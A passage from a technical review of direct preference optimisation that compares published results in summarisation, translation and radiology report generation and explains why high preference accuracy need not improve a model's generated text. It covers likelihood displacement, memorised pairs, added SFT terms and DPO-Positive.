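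The comparison slightly favours the new models because they used a wider beam search, a method that keeps several promising partial texts at each step. That difference cannot explain the whole gain, because Zhao and colleagues also found an improvement under greedy decoding, which keeps only one. The same method gained about 18 times as much on CNN/DailyMail as on XSum, so a result near zero does not necessarily mean the method was applied incorrectly.

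The improvement also depended on the starting SFT checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. It averaged 4.0% from the checkpoint with the best ROUGE score and 4.9% from the one with the lowest perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the reference text.

### Translation with DPO

Yang and colleagues applied DPO to this problem using the translation pairs described earlier, which they ranked by minimum Bayes risk with BLEURT. BLOOMZ gained several points, but it had not had SFT for the tested languages. In a harder case, they fine-tuned BLOOMZ-mt, a version of BLOOMZ specialised in translation, on human translations before applying DPO with one or two pairs per source sentence. The test metrics included both BLEURT, which they had used for ranking, and COMET, which they had not.

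| Test set | BLEURT after SFT | After DPO | COMET after SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, 2021 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| English–Chinese, 2021 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 62.6 | 66.5 | 76.5 | 79.6 |
| English–Chinese, 2022 | 65.6 | 69.5 | 83.1 | 85.6 |
| French–English | 76.9 | 76.4 | 86.6 | 83.4 |
| English–French | 71.2 | 72.4 | 83.8 | 83.8 |

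After DPO, the fine-tuned model scored higher on both metrics on all four Chinese test sets, but lower on both for French into English. On that French test, DPO raised the BLEURT scores of two weaker models, BLOOMZ from 72.7 to 76.5 and BLOOMZ-mt from 74.8 to 76.5, while the fine-tuned model fell from 76.9 to 76.4. All three finished within 0.1 points of each other, and only the fine-tuned model had started above that level.

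Yang and colleagues attribute the poor French results to the rankings. Minimum Bayes risk decoding did not consistently improve the fine-tuned model in French, so the model had little to learn from its rankings during DPO. For French into English, using it to choose among eight samples raised BLEURT by 0.4 points and COMET by 0.1. A signal that weak can explain why DPO brought no gain, but it does not easily explain a fall of 3.2 points in COMET.

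The model had no general difficulty learning the rankings, since the median margin on Chinese–English pairs outside the training data grew steadily during DPO. That measurement did not cover French, so it cannot show whether the model also learned to separate the French pairs while its translations got worse.

A separate experiment on Chinese–English shows how much the choice of test metric can matter. Yang and colleagues trained BLOOMZ-mt with several values of $\beta$:

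| $\beta$ | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 16.4 | 60.3 | 77.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 64.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 64.0 | 76.1 |
| 0.7 | 16.4 | 63.3 | 77.7 |
| 0.9 | 17.6 | 61.8 | 77.9 |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the model's BLEURT score rose and its COMET score fell, both by a large amount. Yang and colleagues noticed that low values of $\beta$ made the model repeat itself, which greatly lowered its BLEU and COMET scores but evidently not its BLEURT score.

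Members of the same group later ranked samples by comparing them with the reference translation instead of with each other. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) had BLOOMZ-mt translate each sentence 32 times, scored the translations with BLEURT, and paired the best with the worst. This gave about 16,000 pairs for Chinese–English and 800 for French–English. They then made a second training set by adding, for each sentence, the two different translations with the closest scores. They again used BLEURT as the test metric.

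Adding the near-ties lowered the test score at almost every distance from the frozen model. It also kept the trained model closer to the frozen one. The formula for ideal odds predicts this, because $\alpha$ is one half when neither output is really better, and the odds should then not change. The test score no longer fell when Chen, Yang and colleagues used a modified loss that lets a pair count as a tie, so the harm apparently came from forcing a winner on such pairs, not from including them.

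### Separating good translations without writing them

Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, took outputs from six translation systems instead of one. Their dataset, MT-Pref, contains 18,000 pairs, each with the best and worst translation of a sentence according to xCOMET, a neural score they used without reference translations. They had first compared xCOMET with professional linguists' ratings of five systems' translations of 400 sentences. The translation xCOMET scored highest was among the linguists' top choices just under half the time, which matched or beat the other reference-free scores they tested.

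They trained TowerInstruct-7B, a translation model and one of the six systems, in several ways. The table gives results for translation out of English. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model assigned the linguists' best translation a higher probability than their worst.

| Training | chrF | COMET | xCOMET | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.25 | 84.32 | 85.32 | 53.25% |
| SFT on the chosen translations | 53.29 | 84.26 | 85.11 | 58.50% |
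| The same SFT, then DPO | 53.27 | 84.85 | 85.63 | 59.25% |
| DPO without that SFT | 49.90 | 84.64 | 86.14 | 59.50% |

DPO after SFT modestly raised COMET and xCOMET scores and left chrF unchanged. DPO without the additional SFT gave the highest xCOMET score of the four models but lowered chrF by 2.35 points. The high xCOMET score is unsurprising, since xCOMET was used to rank the pairs. Agrawal and colleagues regard a difference of about 2.4 points as meaningful. They observe that this model had the best accuracy of the DPO variants, and so had become better at recognising good translations but not necessarily at writing them.

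The accuracy figures alone are weak evidence for that conclusion. If each of the 400 sentences supplied one comparison, the lead of 0.25 points over the model with SFT and DPO is a single sentence. The training curves that Agrawal and colleagues plotted for DPO without the additional SFT are more persuasive. They show the log-probabilities of both outputs falling while the gap between them widened, a pattern called likelihood displacement. Adding an SFT term on the chosen translation to the loss brought chrF back to 52.42 and raised COMET to 84.99.

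### When the reference answer joins the pool

In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) studied contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a relative of DPO that drops the frozen model from the loss and adds an SFT term on the chosen output. They started from ALMA-13B, an already fine-tuned translation model, and used a dataset of about 20,000 sentences in ten language directions. Each sentence had three candidate translations, one by ALMA, one by GPT-4 and the human reference. They also built pairs from 50 ALMA samples per sentence. They used greedy decoding for all test outputs.

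| Training pairs | chrF into English | chrF out of English | xCOMET into English | xCOMET out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before CPO | 58.53 | 49.49 | 87.80 | 91.91 |
| Ranked by chrF, with the reference | 45.32 | 42.50 | 78.51 | 88.89 |
| Ranked by chrF, without the reference | 60.63 | 51.11 | 89.26 | 90.83 |
| Ranked by xCOMET, with the reference | 59.83 | 47.69 | 89.95 | 92.75 |
| Ranked by xCOMET, own samples only | 59.52 | 49.02 | 89.35 | 92.69 |

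In the second row, the reference was always the chosen output. CPO on these pairs lowered chrF by 13 points into English, even though chrF had been used to rank them. SFT on the same references lowered chrF by only 1.6 points into English and raised it by 0.8 out of English. The comparison with the rejected outputs must therefore be the main cause of CPO's drop. When the reference was left out of the pool, CPO raised chrF in both directions.

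In translation out of English, ranking by chrF without the reference also raised chrF but lowered xCOMET by about a point, while ranking by xCOMET raised xCOMET and lowered chrF. Using ALMA's own samples reduced this conflict. It gave most of the xCOMET gain available from the three-candidate pool, while chrF fell by only 0.47 points out of English and rose by a point into English. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that translations from one system are more alike in other respects, so ranking them by one score is less likely to affect another.

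In tests that varied the quality of ALMA's samples in the pairs, CPO worked best when the chosen outputs scored about 5% above ALMA's ordinary translations and the rejected ones about 10% below. Much worse rejected outputs reduced the gain. Pairing the best sample with the worst is therefore not always the best choice, even though it gives the most reliable labels.

### Radiology reports, with and without a ranking

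In *μ² Tokenizer*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to a 1-billion-parameter model that writes reports on CT scans. They first trained the model on radiologists' reports with SFT. They then had it generate many reports and scored these against the originals with GREEN, which uses a language model to find clinically significant errors and gives a score from 0 to 1. DPO trained the model to prefer the reports with the highest scores.

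| Dataset | GREEN after SFT | After DPO | ROUGE-1 after SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbdomenAtlas | 0.281 | 0.346 | 0.529 | 0.567 |
| CT-RATE | 0.384 | 0.429 | 0.517 | 0.539 |
| AMOS-MM | 0.339 | 0.400 | 0.421 | 0.459 |

Li and colleagues used GREEN both to rank samples and to test the model. ROUGE-1, which they did not use for ranking, rose on all three datasets, while BERTScore rose slightly on two and did not change on the third. These are among the clearest gains from DPO on a model's own samples after SFT. But Li and colleagues compared the SFT model only with the same model after further training, so they could not tell how much of the gain depended on GREEN's ranking.

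In *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation*, Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs for chest X-ray reports without ranking outputs or using similarity scores. The chosen output was the radiologist's report on the image, and the rejected one was a randomly selected report on a different image. The model generated none of the reports used for training.

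Such pairs still carry information. Suppose that one of two reports, $a$ and $b$, belongs to image $x$. If reports occur with overall frequency $p(y)$, the odds that $a$ is the right one are

$$\frac{p(a\mid x)/p(a)}{p(b\mid x)/p(b)}$$

The Bradley–Terry model reproduces these odds if the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

This reward is high for a report that fits the image much better than it fits images in general, and near zero for stock phrases that would suit almost any patient. Training on random pairs therefore teaches the model to write reports that are relevant to the image, even though the pairs contain no judgement about the quality of the model's own outputs.

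Samokhin and colleagues tested five trained models. Their main metric was RadCliQ, a composite score designed to match radiologists' judgements, which they inverted so that higher is better. All five models improved on two large datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus, and nine of the ten gains were statistically significant. The largest gain was from 0.626 to 0.673. On a third dataset, IU X-Ray, which has a different reporting style and was not used in the DPO training, two models improved and three got slightly worse.

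A radiologist also compared 100 pairs of reports written by one model before and after DPO, preferring the later version in 33 cases and the original in 7, with 60 ties. But more detailed reports were not always more accurate. One report that Samokhin and colleagues present as an improvement describes a large right-sided pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and then a small to moderate one on the same side. The radiologist's report on that image mentions no effusion.

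DPO after SFT can evidently improve a model without ranking. Some of the improvement in the GREEN experiment may therefore have come from contrasting reports, regardless of how they were ranked, or from more training. Separating these effects would require training the same SFT model on ranked pairs, on the same pairs with shuffled labels, and on random reference answers, then comparing all three resulting models with one given the same amount of additional SFT.

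Humans wrote the chosen outputs in both the X-ray experiment and the translation experiment where chrF collapsed, but the rejected outputs differed. In the translation experiment they were machine-written, so the model could distinguish them from the chosen outputs by style alone. In the X-ray experiment radiologists wrote both reports, so the model had to distinguish them mainly by content. This is a plausible explanation for the different results, but it is unproven because the losses and learning rates also differed.

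### The results side by side

The table compares each model with its starting point, which was the SFT model if the study had one. For studies that tried many settings, it shows the settings closest to DPO after SFT or most relevant to the use of reference answers. Ranges cover different test sets or language directions.

| Study and starting model | Outputs compared | Ranking score | Number of pairs | Test on the ranking score | Test on other metrics |
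|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: summaries, BART or PEGASUS | Own | ROUGE | All pairs of candidates | ROUGE-1 +1.6 to +3.5 | BERTScore +4.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues: summaries, PEGASUS | Own | Similarity of the model's own vectors | Random pairs of candidates | Not used as a test | ROUGE-1 +0.2 to +3.7 |
| Yang and colleagues: translation, BLOOMZ-mt after SFT | Own | BLEURT between samples | 1 or 2 per sentence | BLEURT −0.5 to +3.9 | COMET −3.2 to +3.1 |
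| Chen, Yang and colleagues: translation, BLOOMZ-mt | Own | BLEURT against the reference | About 16,000 and 800 | BLEURT lower with near-ties than without | None |
| Agrawal and colleagues: translation, TowerInstruct-7B after SFT | Six systems | xCOMET | 18,000 | xCOMET +0.4 to +0.5 | COMET +0.4 to +0.6; chrF 0.0 to +0.6 |
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues: translation, ALMA-13B | Own | xCOMET | About 20,000 | xCOMET +0.8 to +1.6 | chrF −0.5 to +1.0 |
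| The same study and model | ALMA, GPT-4 and the reference | chrF | About 20,000 | chrF −13.2 to −7.0 | xCOMET −9.3 to −3.0 |
| Li and colleagues: CT reports, 1B model after SFT | Own | GREEN | Not reported | GREEN +0.05 to +0.07 | ROUGE-1 +0.02 to +0.04 |
| Samokhin and colleagues: X-ray reports, five models | Radiologists' reports | None | 1 per report in each pass | No ranking score | RadCliQ 0.00 to +0.05; −0.04 to +0.09 on IU X-Ray |

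When the preference pairs came from a model's own samples, the score used to rank them usually rose on held-out inputs, with French–English as the exception. Other metrics improved less consistently and accounted for most of the small declines. The only large declines came from training on pairs that preferred the human reference to machine translations.

French–English also comes closest of these cases to the puzzle of a model that learns its pairs but writes slightly worse text, although Yang and colleagues did not measure the margins there. In the more recent *AD4EDU* (2026), a benchmark of audio descriptions for university lectures, DPO lowered chrF and BERTScore for all nine SFT models. Liu and colleagues and Agrawal and colleagues do report ranking accuracy beside test scores, but they calculate it from the probabilities of the outputs rather than from the implicit rewards that DPO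 software uses.

Published results probably make the method look more reliable than it is. Seven of the eight studies in the table introduce a new method or dataset, so their researchers had an incentive to look for settings that worked. In the eighth, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined an existing method and found the largest failures.

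## Why high preference accuracy need not improve the generated text

DPO can separate nearly all of its training pairs without making the model write better. This is partly because the loss depends only on the gap between the changes in probability of the chosen and rejected outputs, so the loss can fall while the chosen output becomes less likely. Preference accuracy also compares only the two stored texts in each pair, and the model may write neither when it answers on its own.

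### What the gradient controls

Let $u_w$ and $u_l$ be the changes in log-probability that training has brought to the chosen and rejected outputs:

$$u_w = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}, \qquad u_l = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

The margin is then $m_\theta=\beta(u_w-u_l)$ and the loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(m_\theta)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m_\theta)$. Since the frozen model does not change with $\theta$, only the trained model's log-probabilities contribute to the rest of the gradient:

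$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the first term in the brackets pushes the chosen output's probability up and the second pushes the rejected output's probability down, with the same weight. Adding the same number to both $u_w$ and $u_l$ changes neither the margin nor the loss. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that driving the rejected output's probability to zero is enough to minimise the loss, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen output's probability.

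Lowering the probability of the rejected output is often the easier way to widen the margin. Halving the probability of a rejected output that was already one in a million widens the margin as much as doubling the probability of the chosen output. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *BPO* that a model can make a rejected answer less likely by favouring almost any other token, whereas making a particular answer more likely requires getting many specific tokens right.

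### A pair that counts as correct

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the frozen model gives the chosen output a log-probability of −40 and the rejected output −42. Training lowers these to −44 and −60. The margin is

$$m_\theta = 0.1\,\big[(-44+40)-(-60+42)\big] = 0.1\,(-4+18) = 1.4$$

The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.22 and the pair counts as correct. But the chosen output's log-probability has dropped by 4, which makes that output about 55 times less probable than before ($e^4 \approx 55$).

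Both texts were very unlikely to begin with. A log-probability of −40 is about four chances in a billion billion, so the probability they lose is negligible in itself. Any damage comes from the changed next-token probabilities, which also affect other outputs. If the chosen output has 50 tokens and its log-probability falls by 4, spread evenly, each token becomes about 8% less likely. A token at 0.80 drops to 0.74, and greedy decoding would probably still pick it. If the whole drop falls on one token, that token goes from 0.80 to 0.015 and the model will write something else at that point. The margin, the preference accuracy and the chosen output's log-probability are the same in both cases.

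### Why the chosen output falls

The gradient pushes the chosen output up, so a fall must come from the push on the rejected one. Both texts depend on the same parameters. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of their log-probabilities, a small training step of size $\eta$ on this pair changes the chosen output's log-probability by approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

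The first term in the brackets is the direct effect of training on the chosen output, and the second is the side effect of making the rejected output less likely. When the two gradients overlap enough, the second term exceeds the first and the chosen output becomes less likely. The margin still grows, because its change is proportional to $\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, coined the term likelihood displacement for such falls and derived a predictor of them that has the same form as the bracket above, with the sign reversed. It uses hidden representations, the vectors that a model computes from the text so far before it predicts the next token. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ as the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected outputs, their score is

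$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

CHES stands for centred hidden embedding similarity. To test it, Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained models on each group separately. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen outputs fell, while in the groups with low scores it rose.

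An earlier explanation, from Pal and colleagues in 2024, is that displacement occurs when the two outputs differ by only a few edits. The ibuprofen pair shows how this could happen. "The patient should not take ibuprofen with warfarin" and the same sentence without "not" share their first three words, so the gradient terms for those words cancel exactly. After that, training raises the probability of "ibuprofen with warfarin" in one context and lowers it in a very similar one. These updates interfere with each other, so training does little to raise the probability of the chosen sentence.

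Edit distance was a poor predictor in Razin and colleagues' experiment, however. When they grouped the pairs by edit distance instead of CHES, chosen outputs became more likely in almost every group, and the few decreases were small. UltraFeedback's answers come from many different models, so it probably contains few pairs that differ by only a word or two, and the result is weaker evidence about near-copies than about ordinary pairs. Samples from one SFT model are much more alike in wording, and probably in their hidden representations too.

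In pairs with a high CHES score, the rejected output was also often the longer one, because almost all the inner products between hidden vectors are positive and a longer text contributes more of them. If this carries over to similarity rankings, a score that favours short outputs should cause more displacement than chrF with its default settings, which favours long ones.

On-policy pairs face a further limit, which follows from the definition of KL divergence. Over texts sampled from the frozen model, the average change in log-probability can never be positive:

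$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le 0$$

When two random samples are drawn for each input and labelled chosen and rejected, the labels do not affect the sum of their changes in log-probability, which cannot be positive on average. If chosen outputs gain 2 on average, rejected ones must therefore lose at least 2, so at least half of any average margin comes from suppressing rejected outputs. It can even be correct for the log-probability of chosen outputs to fall somewhat, when they are only the better of two ordinary samples and the model is moving towards something better than either. This limit applies to fresh samples. Memorisation can raise the figures for training pairs, and choosing the best and worst of many samples loosens the limit.

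Displacement is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected outputs towards zero, and both fell in Agrawal and colleagues' training curves on MT-Pref. The chosen output's probability may also start to fall late. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), which followed a small Qwen model through training, the chosen output's log-probability rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected output's fell throughout.

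### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues answered this for the simplest case, in which each output is a single token. They fine-tuned a model on the preferred replies to prompts asking whether it agrees with a statement, then applied DPO to one prompt at a time. The figures are averages over ten runs, and the second probability is the lowest that the preferred token reached during training.

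| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No" |

In the third row, the chosen token's probability fell to almost zero, but much of the gain went to the same word without a capital letter. A reader would hardly notice the change, and it would hardly affect a similarity score that ignores case. Razin and colleagues call this kind of displacement benign. They call the displacement in the first row catastrophic, because the model learned to prefer "No" to "Never" but became more likely to answer "Yes".

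The reversal has a geometric explanation. A model stores a vector for each token. During DPO, a token gains probability to the extent that its vector points in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what they have in common. The remaining direction need not be related to disagreement, and "Yes" can gain probability if its vector points that way.

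The same thing happened with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, a judge model labelled refusals as better, and PairRM broke ties. Since the models already refused most requests, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and on those prompts DPO trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

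These pairs were on-policy, and their labels were correct or, at worst, arbitrary choices between two acceptable answers. A similarity score produces many such pairs when it ranks two good translations or summaries by small differences in wording. The effect should usually be milder in translation and summarisation, because the alternatives to a good translation include many other good translations, whereas the main alternative to a refusal is compliance. Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record.

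With long outputs, it is hard to trace where probability moves during training because there are too many possible texts to inspect. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) provides partial evidence. One training step on a single pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the chosen one and had almost no effect on unrelated answers. In the same way, lowering the probability of the rejected output in one pair could also lower that of a similar chosen output in another.

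Sometimes the probability goes to broken text. Yang and colleagues' translation model began to repeat itself at low values of $\beta$. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, traced a similar fault to the special token that ends an answer. One version of their method lowered the probability of many short, well-formed answers, including their end tokens, and the model began to repeat itself endlessly. They left the end token out of the loss to prevent this, but 2.8% of answers at the best checkpoint and 14% at the last still repeated until they hit the length limit.

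### Scoring two texts and writing a third

Training metrics and generated text can also diverge without displacement. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe a case in which the chosen outputs became far more probable but the model still did not generate them.

Manacá-1B is a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its first version complied with harmful requests, and its developers tried to correct this with on-policy DPO. Each pair set a good refusal against a harmful answer that the model had given, both generated by the model itself. They used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and trained twice:

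| Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Preference accuracy on training pairs | Refusals on held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 24 | about 0 | 0.006 | 56% | Not reported |
| $1\times10^{-6}$ | 153 | +0.85 | 1.03 | about 100% | 0 of 16 |

The chosen reward is the average implicit reward of the chosen outputs. A value of 0.85 means that the stored refusals gained 8.5 in log-probability, making them about 4,900 times as likely. The harmful answers lost 1.8, making them about one-sixth as likely. But Menezes and colleagues report that the answers the model generated freely did not change.

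The two facts are compatible because the software computes both log-probabilities on stored text, scoring each token given the correct tokens before it. When the model generates its own text, it has to produce the start of a refusal before it can reach the rest. Suppose it opens with a refusing word 0.1% of the time. If training multiplies that probability by 20, it becomes 2%, and greedy decoding still begins with compliance. The remaining gain, a factor of about 245, can come from later tokens in the refusal, which the model never reaches.

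With only 16 requests, the test rules out a large improvement but not a modest one, since a model that refused 17% of such requests would still refuse none of the 16 about one time in 20. The developers did not repeat the experiment on the second version of the model. They also describe no change on four of the training prompts, which would mean that unfamiliar inputs were not the obstacle, but their wording leaves the number of refusals unclear. Two other attempts with pairs from outside sources also failed. SFT on 1,539 refusals mixed with ordinary answers worked on the second version, which then refused 97.2% of 218 held-out requests, up from about 1–3%. SFT directly trains the model to produce the opening words of a refusal, and the weight on those words does not shrink as they become more probable.

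DPO's push, by contrast, fades as the margin grows, even if the model still ranks the pair wrongly. Chen and colleagues proved how small the loss must become before the order changes. If the frozen model's log-probability for the rejected output exceeds that for the chosen one by $c$, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

For a gap of 10 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the loss on that pair must fall to 0.31. For a gap of 50, which is possible between texts of different lengths, it must fall to 0.0067. By then the weight on the pair's gradient is about one seventy-fifth of its starting value. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the early fading "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. They found that even a frozen model already trained on preferences ranked about 45% of UltraFeedback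 pairs incorrectly.

Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, two open models, became popular for the quality of their answers even though they rank preference pairs poorly. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would let them rank about 99% of the pairs in one validation set correctly (the median over a range of values of $\beta$), but both managed only 42%. Length explains part of the shortfall, because people often prefer longer answers and every extra token lowers a text's probability. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its length raised the figures to 54% and 53%, still close to chance. Neither low ranking accuracy nor high preference accuracy therefore proves how well a model writes, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

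### The sign of the chosen reward

Most DPO software reports the chosen reward beside the margin. A negative chosen reward shows displacement directly, because it means that the chosen outputs have become less likely on average. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) found the chosen reward more useful than the margin or accuracy for choosing between training runs.

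The model in this study, Qwen3.5-9B, acted as a customer-service agent that looks up records and makes bookings by calling software tools. Tang took 161 points at which a successful attempt at a task and a failed one diverged, and labelled the successful action as chosen. Sixteen DPO configurations then varied $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of steps. The published table gives three of them:

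| $\beta$ | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Average score rose from 0.338 to 0.355 |
| 0.20 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | $8\times10^{-6}$ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses on airline and retail tasks |

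The worst model had the largest margin and the highest accuracy. Tang reports that the pattern held across all sixteen configurations, but readers can check only these three. The pairs came from the same 375 tasks used for the test, and the gain of 0.017 has no error bars.

Other results show that the sign of the chosen reward can warn of a problem but does not reliably predict whether the generated text will improve. Manacá-1B had a strongly positive chosen reward, but its behaviour did not change. Sun, Liu and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. The chosen reward dropped below zero under DPO, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks still rose from 35.0% to 41.0%. Accuracy fell on only one benchmark, a 30-problem competition, where the number of correct answers went from seven to two.

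Tang also ran into a simpler mismatch between the training prompt and the prompt used in practice. An early version was trained on pairs that lacked the planning instructions the agent later received, and its score dropped from 0.349 to 0.296. Metrics computed with the training prompt could not have revealed the problem.

### Memorised pairs

A model with billions of parameters can reach high preference accuracy on a few hundred pairs by memorising them, even if the labels are random. In Tang's best configuration, 100 steps of eight pairs amounted to at least five passes over the data. High accuracy after that many passes is weak evidence that the model has learned anything general about good outputs.

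Memorisation can even improve measures that displacement does not affect, such as ranking accuracy on the training pairs. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B for five passes, this accuracy rose substantially only long after the loss on held-out pairs had started to increase. By then the model was reversing its ranking of individual pairs because it had seen them so often.

Accuracy on held-out pairs reveals the simplest form of memorisation, because a model that has only memorised its training pairs scores about 50% on new ones. It does not reveal a shortcut that works on both sets, such as a preference for longer outputs, or a failure like Manacá-1B's, in which a model could recognise good outputs and still not produce them. Control runs with shuffled labels can show how much of the training accuracy a model can reach without any real signal.

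### Adding an SFT term

The most direct remedy for displacement adds the SFT loss on the chosen output, with a weight $\lambda_{\text{SFT}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda_{\text{SFT}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The upward push on the chosen output becomes $\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)+\lambda_{\text{SFT}}$, and the second term stays constant throughout training. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the added term prevented the drop in refusals. In Agrawal and colleagues' translation experiment, it restored most of the chrF lost with DPO alone.

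The weight of the SFT term, $\lambda_{\text{SFT}}$, is hard to set. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\lambda_{\text{SFT}}$ at 1, a common combination, the SFT push is 20 times as strong as the DPO push at the start and about 50 times as strong once the margin reaches 1.4, so the method is then SFT with a small correction from DPO. Averaging the SFT term over the tokens of a 50-token output, instead of summing it, would reduce its push from 1 to 0.02, less than half of DPO's at the start. Cho and colleagues plotted the loss for an example with two outputs. Weights of 0.01 and 0.1 did not correct DPO's fault, a weight of 1 did, and a weight of 10 moved the model far from the frozen one.

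A dominant SFT term can also bring back problems that DPO avoids. In *Surgical Post-Training*, Lin and Han (2026) had a stronger model correct Qwen3-8B's wrong mathematical solutions with as few changes as possible, producing about 4,000 pairs of closely matching texts. SFT on the corrected solutions steadily damaged the model's ability to follow general instructions, while DPO on the same pairs slightly improved it. SFT also raised the probability of the incorrect solutions, because they shared most of their text with the correct ones. DPO showed a different weakness late in training, when the chosen reward stopped growing and the rejected reward dropped steeply.

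Razin and colleagues found that removing troublesome pairs raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the data is a serious drawback for a small dataset, though similarity scores make new pairs easy to create.

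### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises a pair only when its chosen output has become less likely than it was under the frozen model. In the form that Cho and colleagues give, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(m_\theta - \lambda\,\max(0,\,-\beta u_w)\big)\Big]$$

In the worked example, $\beta u_w$ is −0.4, so the penalty is $0.4\lambda$. A $\lambda$ of 3.5 cancels the margin of 1.4 and returns the loss to 0.69, as if the model had learned nothing from the pair. The developers of Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, adopted DPO-Positive after trying several other methods. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) gives a $\beta$ of 0.05 and a $\lambda$ of 2.5, but it places the penalty outside $\beta$, so the equivalent $\lambda$ here is 50. The report does not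 give the improvement over plain DPO.

Sun, Liu and colleagues compared DPO-Positive with DPO on mathematics benchmarks, where DPO-Positive averaged 44.9% and DPO averaged 41.0%. But five problems in the 30-problem competition account for 3.3 points of the 3.9-point difference, and on another benchmark DPO-Positive scored 30.9%, below DPO's 39.3%. An SFT model trained in a separate project scored 44.4%, so most of the advantage over DPO did not require preference pairs.

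The penalty disappears once the chosen output is back at its original probability. The loss is then the same as DPO's, and suppressing the rejected output is still the easiest way to lower it. Cho and colleagues instead replace the rejected output's probability in the loss with a mixture of the trained and frozen models' probabilities. The mixture cannot fall to zero, so suppressing the rejected output eventually stops lowering the loss, and only making the chosen output more probable can lower it further.

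None of these changes would necessarily have helped Manacá-1B. Its chosen outputs were already much more probable than they were originally, so DPO-Positive would have applied no penalty.

### Lower learning rates and early stopping

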